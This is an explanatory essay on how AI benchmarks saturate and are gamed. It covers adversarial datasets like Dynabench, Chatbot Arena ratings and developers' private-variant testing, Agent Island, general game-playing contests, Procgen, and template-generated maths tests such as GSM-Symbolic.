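Dynabench is a website on which people try to catch out language models. Researchers at Facebook and several universities built it after older tests had worn out quickly. One of those tests, GLUE, saturated within a year, although its makers had thought it beyond the methods of the time. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe how a round works:

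1. The organisers put one or more of the best current models online.
2. People write examples that they hope the model will get wrong, and see its answer at once.
3. Other people check the examples, so that a mistake counts only if the model was really wrong.
4. Developers train a better model on the collected examples, and it becomes the target in the next round.

Dynabench opened with four tasks: judging whether one statement follows from another, answering questions about a passage, telling positive from negative reviews, and detecting hate speech. The four collections held about 268,000 examples, and models made confirmed mistakes on 33% to 44% of them, depending on the task. The people writing the examples were looking for the models' weak points, so a model would fail far less often on ordinary text. Kiela and colleagues chose to test the worst case because people may rely on such models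 in critical systems.

Examples of this kind are expensive. Each example cost about $0.50 to write and check in one ordinary collection for the first task, and $0.64 in another. In ANLI, an earlier project that supplied Dynabench's first three rounds for that task, the cost was about $1.00. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to keep rising, because organisers also pay for failed attempts, and more attempts fail against a better model. If an attempt costs 20 cents, a successful example costs 60 cents when one attempt in three succeeds and $2 when one in ten does. In ANLI's later rounds, the confirmed success rate of paid online workers fell below one in ten. The pooled figure for the same task is 33%, so the researchers seem to have calculated the two rates differently. They are betting that such tests will last long enough to justify the price.

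They also considered how to compare models when the test keeps changing. They recommend testing each model on every round so far and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. Otherwise people might concentrate on one weakness while newer models lose skills that earlier rounds had tested. But Dynabench publishes its examples for developers to train on, so a high score on an old round may only mean that the model was trained on it, a problem the paper doesn't discuss.

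### The 20-round experiment

Most projects of this kind had stopped after one to three rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds to see what would happen if people kept going. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and Michael Faraday's family.

Paid workers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or didn't. The team divided them into three groups, which differed only in the opponent:

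- no model
- a model that stayed the same throughout
- a model that the team retrained after every round on everything the group had written

Each group wrote 550 sentences a round, or 11,000 in all. At least three other people labelled each sentence, and the team discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. Workers who faced a model earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it and passed this check.

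The opponent changed what people wrote. In the last round, someone in the group without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while someone facing the retrained model wrote that "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". Checking the second claim takes some counting, and the model got it wrong.

To compare the three collections, the team trained the same starting model on each, then tested the resulting models on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written about the same passages, with no model to fool. After the first four rounds, the ordinary collection gave the best results. Its benefit then levelled off, while the examples written against the retrained model kept improving performance. By round 20, the model trained on those examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Workers also fooled the retrained model less and less often,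 as Kiela and colleagues had predicted, while their success against the unchanging model stayed roughly constant.

This is good evidence that updating the opposing model between rounds produces better training data, at least for ten passages. Wallace and colleagues chose so few so that the model would improve quickly, and nobody has shown that 20 rounds would be enough, or affordable, for thousands of passages.

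### Why three rounds may be enough

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed the same loop mathematically for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. They assumed that developers can always find a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of its training data, but may not be able to do better. They also assumed that annotators can find every kind of case a classifier gets wrong, which is more than real annotators can do.

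Each round has three steps. Developers fit a classifier to the current data, annotators collect its errors, and the organisers mix those errors into the data. The mixture contains equal parts of the original data and of each collection of errors so far:

data for classifier 3 = ⅓ original + ⅓ errors of classifier 1 + ⅓ errors of classifier 2

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case and the majority decides.

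Suppose ε is 10%. Classifier 1 is wrong on 10% of all cases, and these errors make up half of the data for classifier 2. Classifier 2 can be wrong on only 10% of its data, so it has to get most of classifier 1's errors right. Ignoring constants, classifier 2 is wrong on 10% of those errors, so both classifiers are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of all cases. The same reasoning applies to classifier 3 and the errors of the other two. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong on the same case, so its error is about 1%. In general, three rounds reduce the error from ε to something on the order of ε².

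The constants matter at this size. Classifier 1's errors are half of classifier 2's data, so classifier 2 could be wrong on 20% of them and still meet its 10% limit. If we allow for this throughout the argument, the error is at most 6ε². That is 6% when ε is 10%, and 0.06% when ε is 1%, which is proportionally a much larger improvement.

More rounds may not help, because each new collection of errors reduces the older ones' share of the data. The tenth classifier's data consist of ten equal parts, so the classifier could be wrong on every case in one old collection and still meet its 10% error limit. That would undo the improvement from an earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of rounds, and no choice of weights in the mixture or the vote, guarantees an error below ε²/8.

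A nested design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³, by treating the whole three-round loop, including its vote, as one classifier. The organisers run the loop, collect the errors of its vote, mix them in and run the loop again, until they have three votes. A final vote among those three decides. The researchers prove that this design cannot guarantee anything better than the order of ε³, so it falls short of the ε⁴ that would result if each layer squared the error of the one below.

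| Design | Classifiers | Order of the guaranteed error | With ε = 10%, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 1 | ε | 10% |
| Loop, three rounds | 3 | ε² | 1% |
| Loop, more rounds | any number | ε² | 1% |
| Nested loops | 9 | ε³ | 0.1% |

The limit on extra rounds is a worst-case result. The loop gets stuck on some tasks, but the result doesn't establish how common those tasks are. To find out, the team simulated the loop on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and on a set of sentence pairs. They used only cases that an initial model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. In 100 runs on the pictures and 50 on the sentence pairs, the average error levelled off above zero.

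The theorem may still be consistent with the 20-round experiment, where later rounds clearly helped, because its rounds accomplish more. The theorem's annotators find every kind of error in a single round, whereas Wallace's workers wrote 550 sentences per round. Twenty real rounds might therefore amount to only two or three of the theorem's.

### Collecting faults along with errors

The loop also has trouble with wrong labels. Suppose a coin toss decided the labels of 20% of the cases. Even the best possible classifier will disagree with half of those labels, or 10% of all cases. If a classifier also makes real mistakes on another 10%, half of its apparent errors come from random labels. Mixing these errors with the original data in equal parts raises the share of randomly labelled cases from 20% to 35%. Shirali and colleagues prove that when this share is larger than ε, the data soon concentrate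 on the randomly labelled cases, and classifiers trained on them can become worse at the cases with sound labels.

All these results are about training classifiers on the collected data, so they bear only indirectly on a benchmark that uses its new questions just for testing. The three-round limit therefore doesn't show that testers should stop replacing questions after three editions.

The drift towards bad labels carries over more easily, because it comes from choosing cases that a model fails. Suppose testers have 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer in the key. A model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly fails 95 of them and, we assume, all 50 faulty ones. If the testers keep only the questions it failed, about a third of their test is faulty. If the model answers 99% correctly, only about 10 sound questions remain beside the 50 faulty ones, so five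 in six are faulty. Such a test therefore needs more checking as models improve. For Humanity's First Exam, its set of easy questions, Google also kept only those that some model had got wrong, which may be one reason it had to discard so many as faulty.

### Chatbot Arena

Users supply the questions on Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Since 2023, anyone has been able to enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers cannot memorise users' future questions, and there is no answer key to leak. If new questions alone could stop developers from preparing for a test, they should do so here.

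Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from pairwise contests. Each model has a strength, and

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time and one with a 10-point lead wins barely more than half the time.

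In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of a new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the version people could download was different. Meta had tuned the Arena version for "conversationality", which it disclosed only in small print. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the public version to the ranking, and it came 32nd, according to The Decoder.

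Both versions answered fresh questions, so memorised answers can't explain a gap of 30 places. Presentation explains part of the gap. When Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so either the adjustment misses much of what voters liked or the experimental version was also better in other ways. The public version was respectable by other measures, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time.

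Meta denied training on test sets, and The Verge noted that submitting a special version was not explicitly against the rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

### Trying many variants

Meta had also used Arena to choose among versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models with samples they took from the site themselves. They found 27 private Meta variants in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. Google had 10 private variants between January and March. Each company could see how its variants scored and publish only the best result. (Many of the researchers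 work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena.)

Choosing the best of many scores can help a developer through luck alone. If ten equally good variants get slightly different scores by chance, the highest overstates how good they are. To measure this, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Choosing the best score can also help a developer find a variant that really does suit Arena's voters better. Two different candidates for another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

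The researchers also simulated the advantage, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error for Cohere's identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

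LMArena seems to be right about luck. A gap of 17 points is within the margin of error, and fresh votes will correct a lucky score. But if voters like a variant because it is chatty and uses a lot of formatting, fresh votes won't correct its score, because voters will still like that style when they ask new questions.

According to The Decoder, Arena's operators wrote that if early testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the aim is to please people like Arena's voters. Chollet similarly accepts performance on a task as the right measure when the task is the end goal. It is less reasonable for a buyer who uses the ranking to judge accuracy, because tuning a model's tone can raise its rank without making it more accurate, and new questions don't prevent this.

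### Training on yesterday's votes

Companies can also learn from the conversations that pass through their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

To test how much such data help, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training mix came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

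| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena replied that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human voters is not representative of its site. Also, because MMLU measures knowledge, the flat scores show that the model learned few new facts, but not whether it became better at conversation in general. A comparison on requests from a different group of users would settle that. The experiment still shows that a developer can gain a lot from practising on this kind of request, which is domain-specific overfitting if the gain does not extend to other kinds.

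Arena also receives many repeated questions. Cohere received about 197,000 requests through the site, and removing exact and near duplicates within each month cut the total by a fifth on average. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Users like puzzles they have seen elsewhere, such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

The site has since changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that its developer tested privately has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that previews a model on the site before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules address lucky scores and what Meta did, but they do little about tuning to voters' tastes, because developers may still test several private variants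 and Arena still shares the conversations with them to help them improve their models.

### Agent Island

Connacher Murphy's *Agent Island* (2026) uses models as both players and judges, with no human voters. The game is based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under made-up names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The last two players each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to get rid of rivals without offending them too much.

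The test has no questions to leak, and it gets harder as better models join. Each model has a skill rating, and its chance of winning a game is its rating divided by the sum of all seven players' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest rating, 5.64. Against six opponents rated 1, it should win 48% of games, but against six rated 3, only 24%. A new model can always beat the current leader, so the scale has no maximum. Murphy points out that the test could still saturate if the best models became about equally good and won about equally often.

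In 999 games between 49 models, GPT-5.5 scored well above GPT-5.2 (3.10) and GPT-5.3-Codex (2.86). It should beat GPT-5.2 in about 64% of head-to-head games.

The ratings may partly reflect which models were on the jury. When the two finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if it came from their own company. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic's. The players' names didn't reveal their companies, so perhaps models favour a style of argument like their own. This preference can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over the next two models, which also come from OpenAI, but it may have widened OpenAI's lead over other companies. Murphy accepts that the rating formula ignores such effects.

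### What a relative rating leaves out

Ratings of this kind come entirely from comparisons between players. If every model in Agent Island became twice as skilled, their chances of winning and their ratings would stay the same. A rating of 5.64 doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is persuasive by human standards, because no humans played. A big lead over other models also doesn't mean that a model can do any particular job. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in the same spring.

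Ratings also become hard to compare over time if old players leave. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the operators had officially retired only 47. Meanwhile, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 keeps a rating earned mostly in English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, reordered the final ranking. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, so readers can see whose ratings are out of date, but this doesn't correct the ratings. As with dated questions, testers need to keep including some old models so that they can compare results from different periods.

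Developers can also prepare for benchmarks with changing opponents. A developer can't memorise the moves of a rival that adapts, but the rules of Agent Island stay the same from game to game. Murphy has published the logs, including the private conversations and the reasons models gave for their votes. A developer could train a model on them, or have its own models play each other thousands of times. If the model then won more often, the ratings alone would not show whether it had become more persuasive in general or only better at this game.

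## General game playing and Procgen: testing on unseen games and levels

Unlike Agent Island, the International General Game Playing Competition changed the rules as well as the opponents. A group at Stanford University organised it every year from 2005 to 2016. The competing programs did not know which game they would play until the match began.

### Rules that arrive with the match

Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) explain in *The International General Game Playing Competition* that each program received the rules of the game at the start of a match, written in a formal language based on logic. One rule of tic-tac-toe, for instance, is that a player may mark a blank cell on their turn. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines in this language, and chess takes several hundred. Each program had a set time to study the rules, then a set time for each move.

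The organisers created and selected the games. Many were variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Between 10 and 15 programs entered each year.

Entrants couldn't prepare for a particular game, so they worked on methods that might suit any game. The first programs relied on rules of thumb, such as choosing moves that leave the opponent with few legal replies. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, used the study time to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each rule. This went wrong in the last game of the 2006 final, a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had put heavy weight on restricting its opponent, and the best way it found to do that was to give away its own pieces. Its developer could easily have corrected the weights if he had known the game in advance.

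The biggest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that led to the best results on average. It needs no built-in description of a good position. CadiaPlayer won three times with it, and almost every later entrant adopted some version.

Entrants also made their programs faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude, by translating the rules from logic into more efficient code. Both this and tree search help win matches, but tree search is useful for games in general, while the translation helps only with games written in the contest's own language. Genesereth and Björnsson attribute part of the progress to "tuning and tweaking", and they concede that the technology had not found widespread use outside the contests. Entrants could still prepare for the contest's format even though secrecy kept them from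 preparing for a particular game.

The organisers therefore had to vary the kind of game as well. By 2013 they had started to emphasise games made up of several independent smaller games. If a player has to move in two smaller games every turn, with 20 options in each, a program has to consider 400 combinations unless it detects that the games are independent and considers each game's 20 options separately.

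### General Video Game AI

A second series of contests, General Video Game AI, began in 2014. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) write in *General Video Game AI* that most earlier contests had used a single game, and entrants had specialised in it. The entries in one car-racing competition became faster over more than five years, but they also contained more and more engineering for that game. The founders of the new series thought the best way to stop such engineering was "to make it impossible".

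The competition used simple two-dimensional arcade games. In the main track, a program did not receive the rules, but it could use a simulator to see the result of an action. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each action. The organisers grouped the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Anyone could study the public sets. Developers could also submit programs to be tested on a hidden validation set and see a provisional ranking, but results on a separate hidden test set decided the winner.

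Every contest needed new test games. The three contests of 2015 required 30 games with 150 levels, and by the time of the survey the organisers' collection had grown to 120 single-player and 60 two-player games.

YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player contests between 2014 and 2018. It first checks whether the game involves chance. If not, it searches directly for a winning sequence of actions, and otherwise it uses Monte Carlo tree search. This is a little like the big switch, but with only two positions, each covering a huge range of games. Since YOLOBOT kept winning on new sets of games, its makers' knowledge carried over to games they had not seen.

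More computing power would not have been enough to master the games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a study in which tree search improved only slightly when a researcher gave it up to 30 times as much time. The researcher concluded that the variety of the games was part of the difficulty.

A separate track for programs that learn by playing had a weaker test in 2018. The organisers published three games with two levels of each, and kept three more levels of each game secret. On the first game, a neural network that the organisers supplied as an example scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two. A planning program with access to the simulator scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same levels, so the third level was hard for both programs, but the second was hard only for the neural network.

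Only two programs entered that year, both from the same group. A contest for programs that write game rules attracted no entries. Preparing new games takes the organisers the same effort whether two teams enter or twenty, so a test like this depends on steady interest from developers.

### Drawing the test from a distribution

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues had set out a more general plan in 2011, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They say that evaluation overfitting occurs when a program does well in a test but not across the range of conditions the test is meant to represent. One of their examples is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program learns to drive a weak car up a steep hill. The best way to drive the car is well known, so a program that follows it from the start will beat every program that has to learn.

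Their remedy is to test each program in many environments drawn at random from a distribution. In one contest, programs had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in a wind that changed from trial to trial. Suppose calm air, a breeze and a strong wind are equally likely. Controller A, which its developer tuned for calm air, scores 100 in calm air, 20 in a breeze and 0 in a strong wind. Controller B adapts to the wind and scores 70 in all three conditions. A test in calm air alone would rank A first, by 100 to 70, but B has the higher average across the three conditions, by 70 to 40.

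Whiteson and colleagues distinguish between an open and a secret version of the plan. In the open version, developers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like. This is fine if the distribution covers exactly the conditions that matter. If it is only a guess at those conditions, developers may tailor their systems to the guess. For example, if the test winds never exceed 10 metres per second, a developer may build a controller that crashes at 15.

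In the secret version, developers get a fixed set of practice environments and never learn how the testers produce the rest. This gives better protection, but a trusted third party has to run the tests and keep the secret for as long as anyone wants to compare results. Whiteson and colleagues thought this would probably work only for one-off events such as contests, and that researchers tracking progress over years would need the open version. General Video Game AI later took a similar approach, with hidden games and a new set for each event.

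In a third version, testers try to avoid the choice by drawing the distribution itself at random. The helicopter might fly for several days in the wind on an exposed coast, then for several in a sheltered valley. Even if developers know how the testers choose places, the program still has to learn what the winds at each place have in common. But the testers have to decide what sorts of places to include, and developers can fit their programs to that decision too.

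### CoinRun and Procgen

With a generator, the open version takes little effort. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past obstacles that kill on contact. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. The program picks one of three difficulties, then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are about 4.3 billion seeds.

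The team, at OpenAI, trained networks on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. This table gives the percentage of levels that two kinds of network solved:

| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simpler network, training levels | Simpler network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 97.9% | 70.5% |
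| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 75.6% |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 90.0% |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network did 33 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap fell to 19 points with 500 levels, 7 with 2,000 and less than 1 with 8,000. The same generator made both sets, so the new levels were no harder on average. Harder problems could explain much of the drop on the second ImageNet and the fresh SWE-bench issues, but here nearly all of the gap must come from the network practising on particular levels.

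The number of training levels a network needs depends on the game. In a maze game, a network trained on 32,000 mazes still did 5.5 points worse on new ones, and the gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to 16 games, including CoinRun, under the name Procgen. Networks needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on unseen ones. The team also trained networks on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as researchers did with the Atari games that were then the standard test. These networks became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the team put the levels in random order, the results showed that the networks had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

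Generated levels can be faulty too, but the team believed that more than 99% of the levels in each game were solvable, so faults limited the highest achievable score much less than on SWE-bench. The main requirement was computing time. Training on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or 384 hours for all 16.

For routine comparisons, the team recommended training on 500 levels of each game and testing on new ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps between performance on training and test levels in all 16 games for algorithms such as PPO, the training method the OpenAI team had used. That is weak evidence about newer methods, since PPO dates from 2017. The gaps also persist partly because the standard procedure limits the number of training levels. A developer who ignored the limit could close most of the gap by generating more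 levels.

### New levels of an old game

Chollet objects that CoinRun measures only local generalization, the ability to handle new examples of a known task after training on many similar ones. He contrasts this with broad generalization, the ability to handle a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A new CoinRun level has a different layout, but the developers already know that the character has to run right, avoid obstacles and reach a coin. They also have the level generator, so they can "cheat", as Chollet puts it, by producing as much training data as they want.

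Chollet is right about what a high score means. The network trained on 16,000 levels scored 97.8% on new levels of CoinRun, which shows that it was good at CoinRun but is no evidence that it could play anything else. The limit of 500 levels partly addresses the charge of cheating. If everyone follows it, a higher score on new levels shows that one method learned more from the same experience, and Chollet wants tests to control for experience. But the limit doesn't control for the knowledge of the games that developers build into their programs.

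### The master program

Chollet's other objection applies to generators in general. If one fixed "master" program produces every task, a developer who works out how that program operates can solve all of them. He expects this to be feasible because the test's developer had to write the program, so it is presumably simple. He adds that a fixed program limits how varied and complex the tasks can be.

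Suppose a generator makes number puzzles. For each puzzle, it picks one of four rules and two numbers, each with 100 possible values, then prints the first five terms of the resulting sequence. The solver has to find the sixth.

| Rule | Five terms | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number each time | 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 | 27 |
| Multiply by the same number each time | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | 96 |
| Add the last two terms | 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | 21 |
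| Add a step that grows by the same amount each time | 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 17 |

The generator can produce 40,000 different puzzles. A developer who knows the four rules can write a short program that checks which one fits and applies it. The program will score 100%, even on puzzles from new seeds. If the testers add a fifth rule and use all five equally often, the score will drop to about 80% until the developer codes that one too. The testers therefore have to keep introducing new rules, which people have to invent.

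A developer doesn't even need to work out the generator's rules. The deeper CoinRun network solved 98% of new levels after training on an unlimited supply, without being given those rules. The simpler network solved only 90% with the same supply, so access to the generator doesn't guarantee a perfect score.

### Where the argument fails

The objection applies to the number puzzles, but some problems are easy to make and hard to solve even for a developer who knows the generator. A generator could pick two prime numbers at random, multiply them and ask for the original pair. With small primes, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, a person can find the factors by trying 23 primes in turn. If each prime has 300 digits, no publicly known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. Reading the generator's code would not help the developer find them, but the testers would know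 the answer because they started from the primes.

So Chollet's claim is not true of all generators. Factoring would still make a poor test of general ability, because a developer would write the best known factoring method into the program, and the score would then depend mostly on the size of the numbers and the speed of the computer. The problems also never vary in kind, which was Chollet's other objection.

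Strategy games are a more useful exception. In the Stanford contests, each program was given the complete rules but still had to work out how to play well, because the best move in a chess-like game isn't obvious from the rules. A generator of such games could therefore be public without giving away the solutions. Developers could practise on the generated games, though, so testers would need to check how much that practice helps with games from another source.

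### Hidden variants

Chollet suggests a way to turn an ordinary game into a test of broad generalization. A developer trains a system on the game, and an independent tester secretly writes several variants with related but new gameplay. The system's score depends on how much experience it needs to reach a set level of skill on each variant, adjusted for how different the variant is from the original. To measure general ability, testers would average the results over many starting games.

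Two systems might play the original game equally well, at championship level. If one then needs 50 practice matches to become good at a variant and the other needs 5,000, the first has learned something more general.

Chollet's example is Dota 2, a team game with more than 100 characters. OpenAI's program Five beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but in a version with only 16 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below championship level took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. A tester could measure how quickly such a program learns League of Legends, a similar game, or, as an easier test, how quickly it masters new characters. Chollet notes that a strong human player can do well with a new character at the first attempt.

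A 2020 contest based on Procgen took a step in this direction. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers evaluated entries on four new games they had made, as well as the 16 public ones. The new games shared Procgen's style, so they were a weaker test than games from another genre would have been. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 go further, but that benchmark's score depends on the actions a system takes, not on the practice it needs to reach a fixed level of skill.

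Someone still has to write every variant, which is the work that generators were supposed to remove. To avoid it, Chollet proposes a "teacher" program that keeps learning. It would invent tasks that are new and challenging for a particular system but still solvable, and make them harder as the system improves. To keep the tasks from becoming predictable, it would draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world. But a teacher that adapts to each system would give each one a different test. To rank the systems, testers would also need some tasks that all of them attempt, and would have to keep those tasks hidden.

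## GSM-Symbolic, Reasoning Gym and EnigmaForge: reasoning problems written by a program

People have had to write most of the new tasks for tests of general ability, which is slow and expensive. Since 2024, researchers have tried to have programs do more of this work, mainly for tests of reasoning in language models. These programs differ in how much of each problem they make up.

### Templates, formal rules and language models

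The simplest generator is a template. A person takes an existing question, marks the names and numbers that can change, and writes a formula for the answer:

```
{name} buys {a} boxes of {b} pencils and gives away {c} pencils.
How many pencils are left?        Answer: a × b − c
```

With 4 boxes of 12 pencils and 5 pencils given away, the answer is 43. With 7 boxes of 9 and 10 given away, it is 53. The solution to every version is to multiply the number of boxes by the pencils in each, then subtract the number given away.

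A program can instead build a puzzle from formal rules. Suppose a ring, a coin and a key are in boxes 1, 2 and 3, one in each. The program picks an arrangement, say key, ring, coin, and then looks for true clues that rule out the other five. "The coin is in the box just to the right of the ring" leaves two arrangements: key, ring, coin; and ring, coin, key. "The key is not in box 3" leaves only the intended one. To prove this, the program adds the condition that the arrangement is *not* key, ring, coin, and runs a solver to search for one that meets all the conditions. If the solver shows that there is none, the puzzle has exactly one answer.

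A language model can write tasks with less guidance. Given a textbook chapter on loans, it might describe two loans with different fees and ask which costs less over five years. It can vary the situation as well as the numbers, but nothing guarantees that its answer is right.

Chollet's objection that a developer can work out the generating program applies most directly to problems made from templates or formal rules. One formula solves every version of the pencil question, and the solver that checks a box puzzle can also solve it. No short program can solve every problem a language model might write, but a developer can use the same model to write practice problems.

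### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates to check scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that GSM1k imitated with new questions written by people. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. This gave them 50 tests, each with one version of all 100 questions. The researchers read ten versions from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

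Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all now long out of date. Scores varied from one version of the test to another, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also scored lower on average across the versions than on the original 100 questions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

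A further test added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across all such questions, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

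### Chance, larger numbers and unclear questions

The variation between versions was the weakest part of the evidence. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that chance alone produces a large spread in scores on tests this short. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its scores will have a standard deviation of 4 points, so most will fall between 72% and 88%. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation was about 3 points, less than this calculation predicts, probably because all 50 tests use the same templates and a model nearly always gets some templates right and nearly always gets others wrong.

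Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who truly understood a question would answer every version of it the same way, so there should be no spread. That is true of a perfect reasoner, but a person who understands a question can still make an arithmetic mistake. So could these models, which did worse at addition as the numbers got longer.

The numbers had in fact got longer. One original question was about 62 toys, while its template used totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9. This is only one of the 100 templates, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set.

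Długosz and colleagues also retested 20 of the models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote a short program to do the sums, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For two models, the researchers could explain the drop only by patterns learned in training.

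So the new questions were somewhat harder than the old ones, like the new pictures in the second ImageNet. Generating more versions would not have made the comparison much more precise, because each model answered the 100 original questions only once, and a score of 85% on 100 questions varies by three or four points by chance.

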